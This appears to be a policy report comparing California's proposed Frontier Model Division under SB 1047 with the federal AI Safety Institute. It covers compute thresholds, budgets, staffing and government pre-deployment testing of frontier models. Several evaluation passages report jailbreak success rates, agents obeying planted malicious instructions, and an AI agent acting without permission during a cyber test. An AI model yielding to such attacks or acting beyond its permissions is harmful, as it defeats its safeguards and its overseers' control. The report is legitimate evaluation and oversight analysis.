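Choosing a new threshold could mean raising or lowering it, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. Better training data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of a critical harm, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. But if models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless, testing them rigorously might make little sense in five years, when other models could be a thousand times larger.

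An official would start with a list of recent models and the computing power used to train each, then determine which were dangerous. Legislators required the official to consider the computing power used to train covered models "identified as being reasonably likely" to cause or enable a critical harm, but did not say who would identify them. The division's own evidence would be mainly developers' reports. If a company reported that its model had failed at every step of a simulated cyberattack, the official would have to decide whether the model was weak or the company had not tried hard enough to draw out its abilities.

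Those reports would also come only from developers of models above the threshold. If model after model proved harmless, the reports could justify raising the threshold. To justify lowering it, the official would need evidence about smaller models. Developers of those models would not file reports, so someone else would have to test them.

The division could have raised the computing threshold much more effectively than it could have lowered it. Lowering it might have had little effect, because a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power, and only the Legislature could change that figure. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, expected a model trained with 10^26 operations to cost at least $100 million. If it cost exactly that, a 10^25 model would cost about $10 million and would escape the law even if the division lowered the threshold to 10^25. If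 the larger model cost $300 million, lowering the threshold would bring in more models only down to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and falling prices would narrow that range further. The Assembly committee recognized part of this problem, noting that legislators might have to revise the dollar figure if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below it.

Setting the separate threshold for fine-tuning required knowledge that was harder to get. Under the June text, if a company fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer remained responsible for the result. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety after that much retraining. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100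 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. If a developer had trained a model on 13 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations, and each token took as many operations in fine-tuning as in training, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. That is about one twenty-millionth of the bill's threshold. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, though. To learn how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, researchers have to fine-tune models by different amounts and test each one. An official could rely on published studies, but would have to know which ones to trust. The August amendments took part of this decision away from officials. Calvin explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and that no agency could change that limit.

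The March version had also covered smaller models if they were likely to match the performance of a 10^26 model on common benchmarks. That rule could have caught an efficient model without a new regulation, but developers and the state might have argued over which benchmarks counted. Counting operations avoids that argument, but somebody has to keep revising the threshold. If the state missed the January 2027 deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force, so a slow or inexpert office would not have stopped the law from working.

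### Was the division a weaker copy of the federal institute?

The state office was meant to read reports about tests, while the federal office was meant to run them. Their duties overlapped in one area, since both were meant to publish guidance on the same dangers. To address this, legislators required in the final text that the state's guidance and its rules for auditors be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST.

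The division's other duties had little in common with the institute's work. The institute could not require yearly reports from developers or change the legal definition of a covered model. The division had no research programme and no duty to test models. The July text did not prevent its staff from running an openly available model while preparing guidance, but legislators gave them no right to use a company's unreleased model and did not design CalCompute as a test laboratory for the division. Calling the division weaker than the institute is misleading because the two offices would have done mostly different jobs.

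The federal side can fairly reply that judging a developer's tests takes much of the skill of running them, so California would have needed the same scarce people even though it asked them to do different work. A reviewer who had never run an evaluation might accept a low score as proof of safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's doubts about the state's technical capacity support this reply. The June drafters also thought the division might find weaknesses in companies' testing, which it could do only if its staff understood tests well.

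But a reviewer, unlike a tester, doesn't need a computing cluster, and one experienced person can review several companies' tests in the time it takes a team to build and run one. The division would also have received reports from every developer of a covered model, which would have made weak tests easier to spot by comparison. It could plausibly have done this work with a small group of people who had run evaluations elsewhere, if it could hire them, but a staff of generalists would mostly have filed the reports without assessing them.

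Auditors would still have needed that skill after the division was abolished. Anthropic noted in August that they would have to measure compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement of "reasonable care" to avoid harm. An auditor can hardly decide whether a company took reasonable care over its testing without judging the tests. The final bill therefore left that judgement largely to private firms, working under rules from an agency with no specialist division. That agency would have had to follow whatever guidance the federal institute published.

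## Money and staff

In August 2024, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the Frontier Model Division and its board would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Legislators dropped the division from the bill soon afterward. NIST could spend a similar amount, up to $10 million that year, on the AI Safety Institute, which already existed.

The published figures are easy to confuse because each may be an agency's estimate of what a bill would cost it, its request for money for a coming year, or a sum Congress has authorised for an office. An office can't spend even an authorised sum until Congress appropriates it.

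| When | What the money was for | Amount | Standing | Posts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Division and CalCompute | Over $7 million once, then over $9 million a year | Estimated | 26, of which 24 ongoing |
| Early August 2024 | Division and board | $5 million to $10 million a year | Estimated | – |
| Late August 2024 | Board and regulations, without the division | Unknown | Estimated | – |
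| Budget year 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Appropriated, from NIST's research budget | – |
| Budget year 2025 | All NIST's AI work, including the institute | $82.7 million | Requested | 72 |
| Budget year 2026 | The renamed institute, CAISI | Up to $10 million | Appropriated | – |
| June 2026 | The same office | $20 million a year | Proposed authorisation | – |

### California's estimates

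The Department of Technology, which would have housed the division under the spring version of the bill, made the first estimate. It expected to spend more than $7 million at the start on recruiting staff and hiring consultants, and more than $9 million a year after that, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis from early May, which CalMatters reproduces. It wanted 26 posts, including two temporary managers to set up the office. The department did not separate the division from CalCompute, so it is unclear how many of these people would have read developers' reports and how many would have run a computing cluster.

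On 16 May the committee deleted several of the division's duties, and its revised analysis described the costs only as "significant". In August the Government Operations Agency gave the Assembly Appropriations Committee the next figures, a range of $5 million to $10 million for the division and board, without a headcount. CalCompute would cost a further $7.4 million a year after its first year, so even the lowest total was well above the May figure. The June amendments had given the division new work, such as resetting the computing thresholds, and a different agency was now making the estimate. The top of its range was twice the bottom, which suggests the agency hadn't worked out whom it would hire.

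Two later estimates by California's Justice Department give a rough idea of how many people that money would have paid for. For SB 53, the frontier AI bill that followed SB 1047, the department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and then about $2 million a year on eight posts and some outside consultants, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53* (2025). For SB 69, a 2025 bill to build up AI expertise in the same department, the California Legislature's analysis puts the cost at $7 million a year for 28 posts, again with consultants. Both estimates work out at about $250,000 a post, and at that rate the division's budget would have covered between 20 and 40 people.

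The eight posts for SB 53 were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, who would have handled incident reports, investigated companies and brought cases. The version of the bill they were meant for left compliance checks to private auditors. Those eight posts cost roughly as much as enforcing a frontier AI law without AI researchers would. The Frontier Model Division would have cost more because it needed people who could recognise a weak test. Enforcing SB 1047 would have cost the Justice Department between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, on top of the division's budget.

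A proposed ballot initiative would create a California AI Safety Commission, whose seven members would certify companies each year, conduct audits, certify independent evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay a company from expanding its AI's capabilities. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's finance director estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many companies it regulated and how it used its powers. The division would have had far fewer powers than the commission but more technical work than the Justice Department, so an estimate between the two seems reasonable. Even the commission's duties, as the Legislative Analyst's Office summarised them, did not expressly include running models.

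California was short of money in 2024. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the General Fund, the state's main account, to run deficits of tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. On 15 August, the day of the amendments that removed the division, Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, told colleagues that it was "a difficult budget time in California". She was talking about all 315 bills before the committee, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), so her remark is weak evidence that cost was the reason for removing the division. The committee's staff never published an estimate of how much the removal would save, and they described the cost of the enlarged board and its regulations as "unknown but potentially significant".

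### Charging the developers

Legislators intended developers' fees to cover the division's costs. The Assembly committee's analysts still counted the full cost against the General Fund, without deducting any fees. This was prudent because the division would have had almost no developers to charge at first.

As an illustration, if the division cost $5 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would owe about $833,000. A covered model had to cost more than $100 million in computing power, so the fee would be less than 1 percent of the cost of training one. If the division cost $10 million, each developer would owe about $1.7 million. With the $5 million budget, each developer's share would rise to $1 million if one of the six stopped making covered models, and to $2.5 million if only two still made them. If none did, the state would have to pay the full cost.

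Companies that could train such models could easily afford these sums, but the division would have depended on fees from very few companies, and their number could change from year to year. A company that opposed the division might also have challenged its fee in court, arguing that the division was spending more than was reasonable.

Under the 2026 ballot proposal, the state could lend the commission up to $10 million if the first registration fees were too low to establish it. The commission would have to repay the loan with interest within three years of first charging companies a yearly assessment. That assessment could reach 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue or, in some cases, of its spending on AI research in the state. At the full rate, companies with a combined $4 billion of California revenue would pay $20 million a year. Because the charge is based on revenue, the largest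 companies would pay the most, and the total collected could grow with the industry.

### The institute's $10 million

The federal institute relied on appropriations. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2024) told an advisory committee in June that NIST would take up to $10 million for the institute's 2024 funding from a research budget that had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million. The institute's share was little more than 1 percent of that budget, and it reduced the money available for other research.

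Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, from $1,627 million to $1,460 million, but both figures include money that NIST passes on to outside projects. Without those projects, its budget fell by about 6 percent. The research budget fell by less than 4 percent, while money for NIST's own buildings fell by almost a third, from $130 million to $88 million. Campaigners for a larger institute budget often cited the overall cut of more than 10 percent, for example in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

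NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a congressional hearing in May 2024 that budget cuts had led to a hiring freeze (Axios, 2024). NIST had also let go of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on standards in other fields, such as electric vehicles. Locascio said the agency would meet its deadlines under the AI executive order, but that continuing would be "very, very tough" without more money for the AI Safety Institute. House Republicans were then proposing to cut NIST's budget by another 6 percent.

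NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. NIST cites an estimate by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that about 63 percent of its research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition. The Academies also found lost staff time and damage to specialised equipment. This probably mattered less to people testing AI models than to NIST's physicists, whose instruments need carefully controlled laboratories. But repairs competed with the institute for money. For 2025 NIST requested $178 million to modernise a single building, nearly 18 times what the institute could spend in 2024.

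The institute benefited from belonging to NIST, a large scientific agency. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that NIST had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers. California's division could have shared accountants and lawyers with its parent agency, but NIST also had computer security specialists, statisticians and biologists. The institute could ask them for help without recruiting them.

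The institute probably had a few dozen staff at most, about as many as the division could have employed on $5 million to $10 million. NIST's budget request for 2025 does not give a headcount for the institute, but it lists 28 existing posts in the AI programme that NIST proposed to expand. The institute had announced seven leaders by April 2024.

### The larger federal budget that NIST requested

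Published accounts give different figures for how much the institute was due to receive in 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed $50 million for the institute. The White House budget proposed $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department, and *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, used the same figure.

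NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) explains part of the difference. The agency asked to expand its AI programme from $35 million and 28 posts to $82.7 million and 72 posts, an increase of $47.7 million and 44 posts. The submission does not divide this increase between the institute and NIST's other AI work. The $50 million figure is therefore probably the whole increase, rounded up, and the institute would have received only part of it.

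Pay and benefits for NIST's own staff made up $5.7 million of the increase, or about 12 percent. NIST planned to spend $14 million on grants and $13.5 million on research contracts, so more than half the money would have gone to people outside the agency. The rest was mainly for communications and utilities, outside services and equipment.

Of the 44 new posts, 14 were for computer scientists, 12 for IT specialists and 10 for social scientists. The rest were for programme managers and support staff. None of the job titles mentioned biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. NIST presumably expected to find that knowledge among its existing scientists, at other agencies or through contracts. It assumed hiring would take time, and budgeted for only 33 full-time staff in the first year.

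NIST told Congress that with the increase it would use new testing facilities to evaluate three benchmarks in 2025, rising to twelve a year by 2029. Without the increase, it predicted none in any year. NIST had reason to understate what it could do without the money, and the institute did test models on its small budget. But the request shows that NIST considered $10 million far too little for the work the executive order had assigned it.

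Supporters were still asking for the $47.7 million in May 2025. In a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), they noted that the law let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the institute. By then its staff were at risk too. In February, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, roughly 15 percent of its employees, mostly those still on probation. Cutting probationary staff is especially dangerous for a young office, where most people are recent hires.

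The institute's allocation had not grown by 2026. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, reports that Congress rejected the administration's plan to cut NIST by 43 percent and gave it $55 million for AI. Of this, $10 million was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's name since June 2025. The other $45 million was for AI research, including model evaluation, so CAISI's allocation may understate NIST's total spending on testing.

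In June 2026 a House bill proposed to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. An amendment would have raised the sum to $100 million, but its sponsor withdrew it. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

Britain committed much more from the beginning. In April 2023 its government announced an initial £100 million, about $125 million at the time, for the taskforce that later became the British institute. That was not a yearly budget, but even spread over four years it would have been about three times the American institute's $10 million a year. California's economy is roughly as large as Britain's, so the state could in principle have paid for a testing office on the British scale, but none of the estimates for SB 1047 came close to that.

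### Hiring against AI companies

California's Department of Technology told legislators that private employers often paid generative AI specialists two or three times as much as the state did, and could add bonuses and shares. The department therefore planned to rely heavily on consultants, who would cost almost as much as the permanent staff under its plans for CalCompute. The Assembly committee's analysts expected the Government Operations Agency to have the same trouble staffing the Frontier Model Division.

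Hiring consultants avoids the limits on state salaries, but many of the few people who understood frontier models in 2024 had worked for the developers or might want to later. An office that read companies' confidential safety reports would need strict conflict-of-interest rules, which would exclude some of the best candidates. Consultants also take their experience with them when they leave. The department seems to have recognised this, because it asked for money to train state employees and warned that it might need to spend more on consultants if the training was underfunded.

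NIST had the same problem with pay. The highest salary in its request for new AI staff was $163,796, for senior computer scientists, and the lowest for a computer scientist was $99,097. It budgeted the same amounts for IT specialists and social scientists at the same grades, although companies compete much harder for some of these skills than others. Even the average wage in California's research industry, $215,968, was about a third more than NIST's top figure. According to the study published by CalChamber (2024), that average covers more than 111,000 workers at almost 3,500 establishments, so it is a poor guide to pay at frontier developers. If the ratio California reported also applied to NIST's senior grade, a private employer would have offered about $330,000 to $490,000, not counting any shares.

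Some people accept a large pay cut to do public work. The institute recruited Paul Christiano, who could have earned more at a company. An office can start with a few people like him, but depending on them for years is risky, especially when funding is uncertain and colleagues may lose their jobs.

Suppose an office has $10 million a year and spends nothing on computing power, contracts or travel. It could employ 40 specialists at $250,000 each in pay, benefits and overheads, the rate in the California Justice Department's estimates, or 20 at $500,000 each, which is closer to what a company might pay. If it instead divided its budget as NIST planned to divide the 2025 increase, it would have only about $1.2 million for pay and benefits, enough for seven people at NIST's planned cost of roughly $172,500 per full-time employee.

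Forty people would be more than enough to review reports from six developers. They would struggle to design and run tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control on every major new model, and pay for the computing power from the same budget. The same $10 million would therefore have covered more of the work in California, where the division's main job was to read test results. Producing test results costs more, so the federal institute needed help from other agencies, outside researchers and the companies whose models it tested.

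## Testing expertise and what the federal institute did with it

The US AI Safety Institute published its first test of a new frontier model in November 2024, nine months after the Commerce Department named its director. It ran the test jointly with its British counterpart, then also called the AI Safety Institute, whose staff supplied most of the unpublished tests.

### The technical leaders of 2024

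Two of the institute's seven leaders had spent their careers on the technical work it needed. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where a small team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. That team later became METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had worked at NIST for more than two decades, much of it on measuring the quality of fingerprint images and testing biometric systems.

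The leaders NIST announced in April also included Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, from the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher from Stanford. None of the seven was a virologist or a professional hacker. Kelly said at CSIS that she was instead drawing on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise, and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for biology. She was also recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford.

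California's Department of Technology and Government Operations Agency had dealt with AI mainly as customers. In September 2023 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to study how they could use generative AI. By the following spring the two offices had helped produce a report on its benefits and risks, guidelines for buying it, and plans for small trials in areas such as traffic and tax enquiries. The buying guidelines drew on the NIST framework whose development Tabassi had led.

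An official who runs such a trial learns whether a chatbot gives taxpayers accurate answers and keeps their data private. This is good practice in reading a model's output critically, but it wouldn't prepare the official to judge whether a model can take over a company's network. Newsom's order also asked for an analysis of generative AI's threats to the state's energy infrastructure, which was closer to the dangers SB 1047 addressed.

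When legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division in August 2024, neither the two state offices nor the federal institute had published a test of a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The institute's lead at that point therefore consisted of the people it had hired and the agencies it could call on.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Under a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, American and British staff tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in their own set-up. They fixed the instructions and software, ran the full set, and corrected a few more bugs before writing up the results. For comparison, they also tested the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview,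 though they did not run every test on every model.

The table gives the main scores from this test and from the institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 a month later. The country whose staff ran each test is in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
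| Improving an AI model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber challenges, a model had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. American staff used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. They gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Sonnet's 32.5 percent is therefore 13 challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, which scored 35 percent. British staff used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the experience a person would need. Sonnet solved five of the 14 challenges at the "apprentice" level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience. That was one more than the next best model.

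The tests were better at showing roughly how capable all the models were. None solved any Cybench challenge that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and all failed the three British tasks rated above apprentice level. British staff also gave Sonnet hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On one task, it found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the last one even with hints.

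American staff tested Sonnet on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory work. Without software tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on everything except reading tables from research papers. When staff gave it a programming tool with standard packages for analysing DNA, it slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. But the questions covered ordinary research rather than weapons, and the institute recommended follow-up studies of people doing real laboratory work. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

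The clearest findings concerned safeguards. When American staff used publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Sonnet answered most of their harmful requests. British staff reused an attack they had developed against the previous Sonnet. On a public set of harmful questions, it worked 77.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 97.8 percent within five. Another simple attack raised the share of harmful multi-step tasks the model agreed to do from 12.9 percent to 84.4 percent. These differences are far too large to be noise. Anthropic received the initial findings before release.

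The institutes said only that they had "a limited period of access". More time would probably not have changed the Cybench result much, since halving the number of steps allowed lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than 1 percent. It might have mattered more for jailbreaks, because users keep inventing new ones after release. US AISI and UK AISI called the findings preliminary in their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and warned readers in the technical report not to treat them as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

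### Testing o1

The o1 test, published in December 2024, shows how hard it can be to draw out a model's best performance. The early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report changing their instructions and adding simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they still thought a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 scored 50 percent and the best comparison model scored 67 percent. A reader can't tell how much of that gap came from o1's reasoning and how much from its formatting mistakes.

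On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. It kept solving more as it took more steps, after the other models had mostly stopped improving, so the 100-step limit may have held it back. The British institute wrote that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. The report gives o1's score on apprentice-level challenges as 46 percent in its opening findings and 36 percent later on, and the public summary uses the lower figure. Such an error is easy to make in a hurry, but a regulator relying on the score would need to know which figure was right.

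This time the American institute had help from other agencies. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the cyber tests, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology. The cyber specialists read records of the models' attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Their review addressed a weakness of automatic scoring, which shows whether a model found the hidden text but not whether the same skill would help in a real attack.

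### How much of the work was the institute's own

All the main tests that American staff ran on Sonnet came from researchers outside the government. The staff's own contribution was engineering. They repaired faulty challenges, wrote clearer instructions and gave the models better tools. They ran the cyber and AI development tests on Inspect, software the British institute built and released for anyone to use, as UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* records.

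A developer may have trained a model on the answers to public tests, deliberately or by accident. To check for this, a government needs private tests so that it can compare the model's scores on the two. The British institute made this comparison with its cyber challenges and found slightly lower scores on the private ones, but it had too few tasks to tell whether prior exposure was the reason.

The British tests also used outside work. Just over half of the task types in software and reasoning came from METR, and the British institute built its set of harmful multi-step tasks with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Britain's Home Office advised on a set of questions about crime. Unlike the American institute, the British one had enough specialists of its own to write many new tests and adapt others.

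The US institute was still learning the basics of joint testing when it worked with the British and Singaporean institutes in October and November 2024 to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. According to NIST, the experts met weekly and knew that models had probably already mastered two of their three tests, but went ahead to practice working together.

Even so, the institute published two evaluations within ten months of getting its first leaders, on no more than $10 million. It showed that a small public office could examine a company's model before release and produce results that specialists could check, but not yet that such an office could find dangers the company had missed. There is better evidence for that from 2025. Anthropic reports that the American and British institutes each tested several versions of its defence against jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and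 4.1 before release, and that their findings helped it strengthen the defence. The company has reasons to praise its government partners, but it was also admitting weaknesses in its own product.

### DeepSeek and the institute's own tests

By September 2025, when the institute had become CAISI, it had its own private tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

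In the security tests, staff planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working with. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

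Politics influenced what CAISI tested and how the government presented the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI measured, among other things, how often a model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the jailbreak scores wrong, but comparing national industries is different from determining whether an American company should release its next model.

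CAISI tested a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and chose them before seeing the results. The models' developers could not have trained on two of the benchmarks, including CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. For cyber, CAISI had assembled 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University.

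To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

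DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the lag at about eight months. The two sets of results were consistent on individual tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, where V4 got 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 91 percent. On PortBench, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 60 percent. CAISI found a wider gap because it used private tests, while DeepSeek had reported tests on which V4 did well.

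The eight-month figure is approximate. CAISI gave the five areas equal weight, although every model scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics tests, which left little room for them to differ. A different choice of areas would have produced a different lag. CAISI also estimated V4's cyber score from only some of the tasks. It reported that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

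CAISI could also work quickly by then. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the model available for download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before the model could be downloaded. The public record probably understates what American testers can do, because some American benchmarking has been classified since June 2026, according to CEPA, a think tank.

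### A chemistry test made by a contractor

In October 2026 the institute, by then called CAISSI, gained a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI of San Francisco developed it under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover work such as designing molecules and making compounds, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

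Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. Scale's researchers found no sign that refusals became more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although they had expected this. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of danger, since a model could get half the questions right and still be no help with the steps that stop most would-be weapon-makers.

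Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while the company knew how to build a good test. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. The partnership gave the institute a test that its own staff might have struggled to write, but the work took 20 months from the partnership's announcement. The partnership also raises a question of independence, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025.

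### What a well-funded public tester does

Britain's institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, when the American one was still assembling its team. The British institute had already tested publicly available models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomous action and weak safeguards. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. This is the government's assessment of its own institute, but it is consistent with the institute having studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

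UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, shows how much harder the work has become. Staff built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planned way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra.

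As with "The Last Ones", nobody was defending the network. The staff had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. But the models found routes that the network's builders had not planned, which a test made of known weaknesses could not have revealed.

Building the range took far more effort than running it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months on it and that the fastest run cost about $50 in computing. Even at four times that price, all 12 runs would have cost less than a specialist's weekly pay. The experts had expected the network to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it the first time they were tested, so the institute now needs a harder network. For this kind of test, a public office needs people who can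 keep designing new networks faster than models learn to defeat them.

The British institute does not have all of those people on its own staff. It built the advanced tasks in its set of 95 cyber challenges with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder. It also needs engineers to keep its tests from harming outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute published an incident report about an AI agent that acted without permission during a routine cyber evaluation, and on 1 October 2026 it described security changes to its testing and the work that remained. Testers could worry much less about containing models in 2024, when models failed most apprentice-level challenges.

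### Could California have found the same skill?

California had more people with the necessary expertise than almost anywhere else. Researchers at Stanford created Cybench and the AI development test that the federal institute used on Sonnet. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, created the biology test. The Center for AI Safety, also in San Francisco, led work on the public set of harmful requests. METR, whose tasks the British used, is in Berkeley. Britain announced a San Francisco office in May 2024. The American institute hired Christiano, Russell and Reich from California institutions.

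The state could have worked with many of these people without hiring them as civil servants. The University of California sets its own pay outside the civil service system, so a testing centre at Berkeley could have avoided some of the salary limits that worried the Department of Technology. Inspect and the public tests were free. Perhaps a dozen engineers and scientists with a university contract could plausibly have carried out the American half of the Sonnet evaluation, if Anthropic had let them use the model.

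METR, a small nonprofit team, was testing unreleased frontier models before either government had an institute, so testers did not need official status to be skilled. Most of the expertise in cyber and AI development was in universities and companies, and California could have paid for it as easily as the federal government could.

The national laboratories are a weaker part of the case. Lawrence Livermore, east of San Francisco, designs nuclear weapons and employs biologists and computer security researchers. Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley belong to the federal Department of Energy, though they can look like state resources because the University of California runs Berkeley and helps run Livermore. Outside clients, including states, can pay the laboratories for work, but the department has to approve it and decides who may see classified information. Livermore's staff could have helped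 California with unclassified questions about biology or software.

Using contractors would have raised a different problem, because someone has to tell a contractor which danger to test for, notice when the test is too easy and decide what a score means. In the DualChem project, the federal side chose the subject and understood the risks. California's technology officials had experience of buying software, but that would not have helped them judge whether 600 chemistry questions covered the steps that matter in making a weapon. The state could have solved this by hiring a few people with a background like Christiano's to supervise the contracts, and the division's estimated budget would have covered them. But the plans for the division never included such a team, because the division was supposed to read test reports.

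A testing programme spread across campuses and companies might also be too slow. Developers give outsiders only a short time with a model before release, and professors also have to teach and publish. A standing team can prepare its tests in advance and start on the day the model arrives. California could have paid for such a team, but it would have been expensive. The British team had 30 researchers in early 2024, and one that size would have cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year, at $250,000 to $500,000 per researcher. The Government Operations Agency gave a cost range for the whole division, and $7.5 million is in the middle of it.

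Conflicts of interest would have ruled out some of California's best candidates, and they were just as serious for the federal institute, which drew on the same people. But the institute could balance those recruits with reviewers from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, who had spent their careers elsewhere. California had public health laboratories and a state cybersecurity centre, but no comparable expertise in offensive hacking.

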